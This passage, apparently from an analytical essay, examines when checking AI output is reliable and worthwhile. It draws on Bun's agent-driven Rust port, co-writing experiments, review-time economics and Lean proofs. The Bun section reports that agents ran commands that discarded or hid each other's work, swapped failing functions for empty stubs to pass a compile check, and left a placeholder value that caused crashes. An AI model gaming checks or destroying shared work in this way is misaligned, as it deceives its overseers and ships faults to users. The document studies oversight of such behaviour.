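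Sumner spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried it on three files before having the agents translate all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it. Above all, he had Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks. The tests are written in neither Zig nor Rust, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new version to see whether it behaved like the old one.

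Sumner also watched the agents work, and saw things that would have been hard to learn from the finished code. Two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that could discard or hide one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, he asked the agents to get the code to compile, or translate into a program the computer can run. Some did so by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which would have passed a check that only tested whether the code compiled. The agents were also writing long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. He reports that both habits stopped within hours.

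After every test passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and that nobody had skipped any. He also read a lot of the code side by side with the original, tried the program himself and merged the new version on May 14.

By July 8, the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the developers' own version worked, but Rust left out a necessary instruction when it built the version for users. In another, an agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment calling the value a "stand-in". This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects crashed when they reached the limit. Evidently no test stored that many names, but a person searching the code for unfinished work could have found the comment.

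More faults emerged after release. Bun (2026) published the first stable version in Rust, 1.4.0, on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. Version 1.4.1 followed two weeks later, and its release notes mark at least eight of the faults it fixed as new in 1.4.0 (Bun, 2026). Some network requests had timed out too early, and some downloads had lost their final part. The notes don't show which faults came from the port and which came from the many features that 1.4.0 also added.

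These counts include only the faults that somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. A fair comparison also has to include the old version's faults, 128 of which the new version had fixed by July. Prisma, a company that ran the Rust version early, found that it behaved better than the stable release the company had been testing. Prisma added that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts where Rust's safety guarantees don't apply.

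Supervision of this kind can also shift the bottleneck to whoever decides which changes to accept. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, shortly before the release, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision and complained of repeated delays, though a backlog isn't evidence of defects.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that a project like this needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Few tasks outside software have comparable tests, apart from formal proofs that a computer can check. Sumner's agents had a working program to imitate and a million checks on whether they had succeeded. A benefits agency has no set of correct answers for how many hours of care a client needs, so even if a supervisor restricts what the agent does and reads the log, somebody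 still has to compare the report with the client's circumstances.

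## Is work written together with an AI more reliable?

The main reason to expect good results from writing with an AI is that the human co-author may know the subject first-hand. A caseworker who has met the client can compare a report with the client's circumstances, while an outside checker usually has only the file. But co-authors may find it harder to doubt a text they helped to write.

### Four ways of writing together

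Suppose a caseworker visits a client at home, outlines a care report, has an AI draft it, and then edits the draft. The caseworker knows what the report should cover, so they would probably notice a missing point. But the AI adds dates and amounts that the caseworker may never have looked up. When checking those details, the caseworker is in the same position as any other reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer.

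The caseworker could instead write the report first and ask the AI for criticism. They would then know where every original statement came from, and the AI could add an error only if they accepted a bad suggestion.

If a caseworker and an AI take turns writing passages, an error can spread from one passage to the next. For example, if the caseworker wrongly writes that the client lives alone, the AI calculates her care on that basis in the next paragraph. After several rounds, the caseworker may not remember who supplied which figure.

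A caseworker and an AI can also divide the task by strength. The caseworker interviews the client and decides the hours of care, while the AI extracts amounts from pay slips. It is then clear where each piece of information came from, but somebody must still check that the two parts agree.

Starting from an AI draft seems to discourage editing. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people wrote advertisements without AI, from an AI draft, or with AI feedback on their own text. Those who received a draft revised less, and experts who started from one produced more generic advertisements. Non-experts who received feedback wrote better advertisements than non-experts without AI and caught up with the experts. An editor who revises less also has fewer chances to catch a mistake, although advertisements aren't right or wrong in the way a benefit report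 is.

Fortune (2026) reports a similar contrast among consultants. Some kept control of the analysis and judged the AI's output themselves, which protected them from its confident mistakes. Others, whom the researchers called "cyborgs", refined their work with the AI over many exchanges. They sometimes accepted wrong answers even after asking the AI to check itself, because its justifications were persuasive. If the consultants chose their own way of working, those who kept control may have been better analysts to begin with.

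### What a co-author sees and overlooks

Knowledge of the client can make up for a lack of independence. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors. Forty contradict the client's file, and ten concern things only a visitor would know, such as a second job. An outside checker catches 70% of the errors that contradict the file and none of the others. A co-author catches 80% of the errors about things they saw or heard, but only 40% of those that contradict the file, because they expect their own text to be right.

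| Who reads the drafts | Caught, of 40 that contradict the file | Caught, of 10 only a visitor would know | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Outside checker | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Two outside checkers | 36.4 | 0 | 36.4 |
| Co-author and outside checker | 32.8 | 8 | 40.8 |

These rates are illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the two readers miss errors independently. The co-author catches fewer errors than the outside checker but is more useful as the second reader, because having met the client lets them catch errors that no outside checker can see.

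An AI's criticism may not give its human co-authors an independent check, because the AI's opinion can change once it has seen theirs, as it did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined this in eight models, using cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When clinicians shared their reasoning, the models' later recommendations changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes in harmful ways.

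The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different mistakes. Co-authors who settle on one text early lose much of this benefit of separate opinions.

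### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

Working with an AI can also produce worse answers than working alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" separates tasks that an AI does well from those it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

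For the task outside the frontier, 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials. One group of consultants had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The other 385 consultants, divided in the same way, worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and drafting a press release.

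| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside the frontier:** right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| **Inside the frontier:** quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |

Correct recommendations fell by as much as we would expect if about one in six consultants with GPT-4, and three in ten of those who also had the overview, had adopted a wrong answer from the AI whatever they would have concluded alone. The overview didn't help, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

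A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would often have missed such errors and preferred a wrong report written with AI to a correct one written without it. The graders, who didn't know the right answer, scored each recommendation for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7, while correct ones written without AI averaged about 6.

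The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or, as Lijo points out, they may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment. The results fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would require varying the stakes or telling people the AI's error rate. The consultants did have some incentive, since the top 20% earned a favourable report to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus.

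On the tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on average. Those who scored in the lower half on a preliminary task gained the most. Design experts who regraded the work also preferred the AI-assisted answers, so business students' taste doesn't explain the result. But the graders scored quality, and nobody counted factual errors, so the experiment doesn't show that co-writing with GPT-4 made work more accurate, even on tasks that suited the model.

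The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and the researchers tried only one task outside the frontier. A newer model might solve the case easily, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. The 60.0% is evidence of what happens when people rely on an AI that is wrong, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how often that happens today.

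With a better model, the comparison that matters is between consultants using the AI and the AI alone. Suppose three in ten consultants still adopt the AI's answer whatever it is, while the rest are right 84.5% of the time. If the AI is right in 95% of such cases, the consultants' overall accuracy will be about 88%. They would do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

### Compared with the better of the two

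*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

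The results depended on the task. When people chose among fixed options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the two together did better (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, with only 34 results and an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. Writing a report involves both kinds of task, so working with an AI may improve the prose without improving decisions such as how many hours of care to recommend.

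Results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combinations gained when the person was better (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

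If the person and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People who could tell when to trust the AI would get close to those figures. Participants came close with the birds, but not with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

The 2024 averages may not apply directly to writing with a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the systems sorted or labelled things, and that the experiments predate today's leading language models. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022–23 are counted. People in the experiments also seldom learned whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*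 reanalysed the same studies and found tentative evidence of better results when people received such feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update from October 2026, addresses the first of these objections by including only generative AI. AI agents found 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments with the most unusual results, but remains significant.

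The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a conclusion. In the update, some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better than whichever of the two did better alone. This supports dividing the work on a report according to what people and AI each do well, though experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The update doesn't again report an advantage for creation tasks.

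The update is also joint work by people and AI. The researchers set the rules, the agents did most of the reading, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. By the formula for a clean sample, up to about 9.5% of the papers could still contain a wrong number, even if that agent never misses one. The researchers call their checks a "sanity check" and want larger independent audits.

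Discussing a question with an AI may improve people's accuracy more than receiving its advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Discussing the questions with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Discussing them with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by an estimated 16 points, although that model was right only 39% of the time by itself. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

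Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. The contrast suggests that a co-author who argues with the AI is safer than one who only reads its draft. But the two datasets also differed in their questions and AI systems, so conversation may not explain all of the contrast. Conversation still turned right answers into wrong ones on an estimated 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama.

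People who answered the questions well on their own tended to do well with AI too, but the link was only moderate. An organisation therefore can't assume that its best caseworker will also be the best at writing with AI.

### Physicians who took longer

Using an AI can improve people's work without saving them time. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), 92 physicians worked through up to five cases based on real patients, deciding on tests and treatment as new information arrived. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for the others, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

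The extra time accounts for little of the improvement, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for it. Answer length seems to matter more, since longer answers scored higher and adjusting for length reduced the improvement to 3.7 points.

Length is a concern because the graders gave credit for correct statements but took nothing off for wrong ones. A physician who listed three good tests and one dangerous one could score as well as one who listed only the three good ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI helped physicians think of more of the right things, but much weaker evidence on whether they made fewer mistakes. In a separate analysis, graders judged 4.2% of the answers written with AI highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of the others. They assigned a medium likelihood of harm to 8.5% of the answers written with AI and 11.4% of the others. The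 researchers found little or no difference overall.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. That comparison is imprecise because it rests on 25 answers from the model, and the true difference could be seven to nine points in either direction. The model's lead was much clearer in the 2024 trial on diagnosis, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a median score of 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 92% for the model alone.

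### What co-authors remember and believe

A co-author can vouch for a text only if they know what it contains. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only two of the 18 people in each of the other groups failed to do so.

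Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, even in such small groups. But quoting a sentence tests memory for wording, and someone who can't do it may still understand the argument. The essays also had no consequences for anyone, so the writers had little reason to study them. Only 18 people returned for the fourth and last session, so the study's evidence on longer-term effects is much weaker. If caseworkers forget in the same way, they are less likely to notice if a client's phone call the next day contradicts the report.

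People also feel that a text is less theirs when an AI has rewritten it. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to develop ideas with an AI that either rewrote their ideas or responded with questions or suggestions. Rewriting improved the ideas substantially but made them more alike and reduced people's sense of ownership. Questions and suggestions also improved the ideas, without either drawback.

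It isn't clear what this means for errors, because the experiment measured the quality of ideas, not their accuracy. People who feel a report is theirs may check it more carefully, or defend it more stubbornly when somebody questions it.

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies and also found that work created with AI was slightly but significantly more uniform. They measured similarity of meaning, not shared mistakes. But if 50 caseworkers use the same AI and keep its phrasing and reasoning, they may also keep the same errors. A second caseworker who uses that AI will then be a less independent check on the first.

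An AI can also change what its co-author thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

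The survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the change lasted. It covered one topic, on which many people may not have had firm views, and used an assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased. A human co-author who argued for one side might have had the same effect. But a caseworker who writes with an AI that keeps suggesting reasons for fewer hours of care could come to believe them. A manager who sees that the caseworker and the AI agree might count this as two independent opinions, even though the AI influenced the caseworker's.

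### What a co-author can vouch for

Suppose a caseworker's report contains 40 statements. The caseworker saw or heard the facts behind 15 of them and accepted the other 25 from the AI's draft without checking them. If each of those 25 has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious error, there is about a 12% chance that at least one does, however well the caseworker knows the client. If the caseworker compared the 25 statements with the file and caught 70% of the errors, that chance would fall to about 4%.

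Without that comparison, the organisation can truthfully tell the client that somebody who met her supplied the 15 facts and chose the recommendation. This is valuable because the file might not contain those facts. But the caseworker may have misheard or misremembered some of them, and the organisation has no grounds for quoting an error rate for the whole report.

Even the limited claim requires a record of who supplied each statement. This record is easy to keep if the caseworker and the AI write separate parts of the report. Once they have rewritten each other's paragraphs, it is hard to work out who supplied what.

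An organisation could test whether co-authorship makes its own reports more reliable by randomly assigning cases to a caseworker alone, an AI alone, or the two together. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each report would check it against the files and new interviews with the clients. Without the AI-only group, which most experiments leave out, co-authorship could look like an improvement even if the caseworkers were adding errors to the AI's work. The organisation could test the AI-only reports without sending them to clients.

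## When does checking cost less than doing the work?

A caseworker who checks an AI's draft against the client's file makes the report safer, but the draft saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing the report. The review ratio is the time needed to check an output divided by the time needed to produce it without AI. If a report takes three hours to write and 45 minutes to check, the ratio is 0.25.

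Some drafts fail the check, so a review ratio below one doesn't guarantee that AI saves time. Suppose the caseworker rewrites failed drafts from scratch. If 80% of drafts pass, the average report takes 45 minutes of checking plus a fifth of the three hours needed to write one, or 81 minutes. If only 20% pass, it takes 189 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. Under this arrangement, AI saves time only if the review ratio is lower than the share of drafts that pass.

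### Why the ratio varies

Checking takes less work than doing the task when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. A lawyer might spend an hour looking for a ruling on some point, but a reader with a link to it can confirm in a minute or two that it exists and contains the quoted sentence. A clerk can compare an extracted income figure with the pay slip in seconds. A programmer can run tests on new code in minutes, however long it took to write, but the tests catch only the kinds of fault somebody thought to test for.

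There is no such shortcut for checking a recommendation of 20 hours of home care. The checker has to read and weigh the evidence about falls, medication and family help, which is most of what the author did. Checking then takes about as much work as writing the recommendation, or more if the checker forms a separate view before studying the draft. A single report can contain both income figures and a recommendation like this, and a reviewer who is short of time will be tempted to check the figures and accept the recommendation unchecked.

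In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that the review ratio decides whether AI pays in regulated firms. Where checking costs much less than producing, as in field extraction, a tool is worth using even if people review everything. Ahuja also measured how the form of an answer affects the amount of checking needed, using four AI models and six kinds of financial document work. When the models gave bare answers, a reviewer had to check them all because there was no basis for choosing among them. When the models also cited a passage and stated their confidence, a reviewer who began with the least confident answers could stop after checking 49% of them. In 17 of 20 tests, no more than 1% of the answers were still wrong at that point.

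Having the models recheck their own work lowered the share to 44% but nearly doubled the running time. Ahuja describes this version as the only one that failed to keep errors within the 1% limit, but it stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 tests, which is hardly different from 17. The larger doubt is whether reviewers could skip half the answers in real work. Most of the tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, and when the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

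### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proofs in mathematics are an extreme case of work that is easy to check. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, in a language that a computer can check. Mathematicians mostly use a system called Lean. Writing formal proofs by hand was so slow that few people did it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

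On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it as Lean code without a paper. Reading the 17 million lines of code at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the computer checks, including one in which an independently written program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

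The computer checks that the argument proves the formal statement, but people must check that the formal statement means what they intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

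For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers copied it into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, which guards against a fault in any one of them, like the one Lean had earlier in 2026.

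"Checked in Lean" doesn't always mean this much. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a Lean check may not verify the argument written in ordinary language. They report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof stands on its own, so the theorem doesn't depend on the written version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it by hand.

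### How long to keep checking

Most work has no mechanical checker, so somebody has to decide how long to look for errors. In Lijo's model, introduced earlier, the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. To work out the best V, Lijo adds two costs. In the main example, κ is 5 minutes, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and a missed error costs somebody 600 minutes later on. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the average cost per draft is:

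V + q × [10 × (1 − e^(−V/5)) + 600 × e^(−V/5)]

Catching an error saves 590 minutes. If a draft contains an error, the checker initially finds it at a rate of one-fifth per minute. So if a share q of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking saves about q × 590/5, or 118q minutes. That is more than the minute spent only if q is above 1/118, or about 0.85%. Below that, checking takes more time than it saves.

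Above the threshold, each further minute of checking saves less time than the one before, because the checker has probably already found any error. The best time to stop is when another minute saves only a minute, at V = κ × ln(q / 0.85%). For an error rate of 5%, that is 8.9 minutes. Checking for that long reduces the average time lost per draft, including later damage, from 30 minutes to about 14.

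| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes because the checker always stops at the same point, when the chance that a draft contains an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%. A better AI starts closer to that point, so the checker gets there sooner. Cutting the AI's error rate from 20% to 1% saves 15 minutes of checking per draft, but the client receives just as many wrong reports. The client receives fewer only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, and showing that it has takes about 350 error-free reports in a row.

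Making errors easier to find, by contrast, reduces both the checking time and the share of drafts that are still wrong afterwards. If linked sources cut κ from five minutes to two, the threshold falls to 0.34%. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time then drops from 8.9 minutes to 5.4, and the share of drafts still wrong after checking drops from 0.85% to 0.34%.

The result also depends on whose time a missed error wastes. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that the burden of poorly checked AI work often falls on the people who receive it, such as judges, teachers and clients. If a benefits agency loses only 60 of the 600 minutes and the client loses the rest, checking saves the agency time only when more than 10% of its reports are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the agency would spend the least time by checking nothing.

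### Why over-trust looks efficient

Suppose a checker believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when the real figure is 10%. The checker spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12.3 minutes. Checking and repairs together take about 12 minutes less per draft, so measuring only that time would show a saving. But 8.5% of drafts are still wrong at the end, instead of 0.85%. If each remaining error wastes 600 minutes, the extra errors waste about 46 minutes per draft, which leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

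Trusting an AI too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A checker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about seven minutes per draft. People who are unsure how reliable an AI is should therefore err on the side of suspicion, at least when missed errors are this serious.

Lijo judges whether a time saving is worth its errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks breaks even if each extra error takes 600 minutes to correct. For the consultants who worked on a case that GPT-4 got wrong, the break-even point is about 48 minutes, so using AI was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong recommendation in less time than that.

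Lijo tested some of the model's predictions in an experiment, but the checkers were AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up the correct values one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure and the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Counted this way, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

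The mistakes came from not looking up the relevant values. Whenever the reviewer looked up a value that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the claim unverified but didn't check anything.

The experiment didn't show the gradual increase in checking time that the model predicts. In 96% of the reviews where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either every figure or none, and it switched between the two roughly where the prices made a full check worthwhile. The experiment also didn't really test whether the final error rate stays constant as the AI improves, because a full check of nine figures caught every error.

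### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

The model's prediction that a better AI doesn't reduce errors in the finished work depends on the assumption that looking longer would eventually reveal any error. The prediction fails if a fifth of the errors are invisible in the file. With an error rate of 5%, 1% of drafts contain an error that no check can catch, and about 1.85% of drafts are wrong at the end. With an error rate of 2%, those figures fall to 0.4% and about 1.25%, so the improvement comes entirely from the drop in invisible errors.

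The model keeps κ fixed, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If κ rose from five minutes to eight as the AI improved, the threshold would rise from 0.85% to 1.36%, and the checked work would contain more errors than with the worse AI. The model also assumes repaired drafts are sound. A checker who introduces errors into 1% of sound drafts would do more harm than all the missed errors in the table.

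If checkers stop as soon as they find an error, instead of reading for a fixed time, 0.60% of drafts are still wrong after checking when the AI errs 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. The more accurate AI therefore leaves slightly more drafts wrong. Lijo also tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and the exact formula for checking time did not hold under them. But over-trust never made the work slower or more accurate in any of the 12 comparisons, and in 11 it made the work both faster and less accurate.

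### What checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few measured comparisons between the time needed to review work and to produce it. The OpenAI researchers asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to create tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, the experts estimated that the work took 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to assess an AI's version. If somebody reviews every output at that pace, even an instant and flawless AI can't make the work more than about 3.7 times faster (404/109).

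GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times after including review and assuming that an expert would redo any draft that wasn't better than the human version. The older GPT-4o beat the human version only 12.5% of the time, while reviewing a draft took 27% as long as doing the task. Trying GPT-4o first would therefore have made the work slower.

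Redoing every draft that doesn't beat an expert's is too strict. Other experts later rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the drafts needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. But the graders only had to decide which piece of work was better. Tracing every figure to its source might have taken longer than 109 minutes, and nobody measured how many errors the graders missed.

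The cap is also imprecise because the experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, though other professionals reviewed their reports. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of about 9.5 hours for the same set of tasks. Using that average would lower the review ratio to 0.19 and raise the cap to about 5.2.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects instead of relying on their estimates. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up using newer tools (METR, 2026), ten programmers from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were an estimated 4% faster, though neither result rules out a slowdown.

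The follow-up probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. Neither study timed checking separately. When programmers in the first study used AI, they spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing problems that reviewers had sent back, compared with 9.7 minutes when they didn't, but by Lijo's analysis this difference could be due to chance.

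People report larger benefits in surveys. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR doubts the gain was that large, partly because its own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a survey by Workday, which estimated that people lose about 37% of the time AI saves them to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. If that is right, AI still saves time overall. But Workday sells business software, and people may estimate the hours they lose as poorly as the hours they save. The survey also can't show how many errors remained after the corrections.

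### Handing the check to a second AI

An AI can check a draft in minutes at little cost, so organisations have a reason to use one. In Song's test, one review by the model that wrote the material and one by an outside model together caught 56.7% of the planted errors. That was more than two reviews by the original model caught, but the mixed pair still missed about 65 errors.

The difference between the models may not be why the mixed pair did better. The pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The comparison also relies on same-model records that Song couldn't verify. Song excluded one other set of same-model reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

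False alarms add to the human's work. Based on the study's averages, roughly three in four of the problems reported in a same-model review matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults nobody had planted, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

Lijo's model can be used to estimate the benefit of such a check. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and two AI reviewers remove 56.7% of the errors without adding any. The error rate drops to about 2.2%, and the best human checking time drops from 8.9 minutes to 4.7. But the remaining errors are probably the harder ones. If κ rises to eight minutes as a result, the person should check for only 3.7 minutes. The sum of checking time and expected loss from errors still falls, from about 14 minutes per draft to 12, but 1.36% of the reports the client gets will be wrong, compared with 0.85% without the AI reviewers.

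An AI can also point a human checker to possible errors without deciding anything itself. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food assistance payments compared two ways of directing staff. In the first, a statistical model picked out risky cases, and staff searched them for errors. In the second, staff checked specific discrepancies that an AI had flagged, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched unflagged cases. Both methods brought 25 jurisdictions below the 6% error rate that triggers cost-sharing. In the median jurisdiction, the first method cost about seven times as much as the second.

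Much of that advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and staff correct 80% of the real ones, so each corrected error takes about eight minutes. Searching one part of a file, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. If one part in ten contains an error, each corrected error takes 200 minutes. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, but nobody has shown that an AI can flag these errors so accurately in real files. The estimates also leave out the cost of building the system.

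### Will human checking become the bottleneck?

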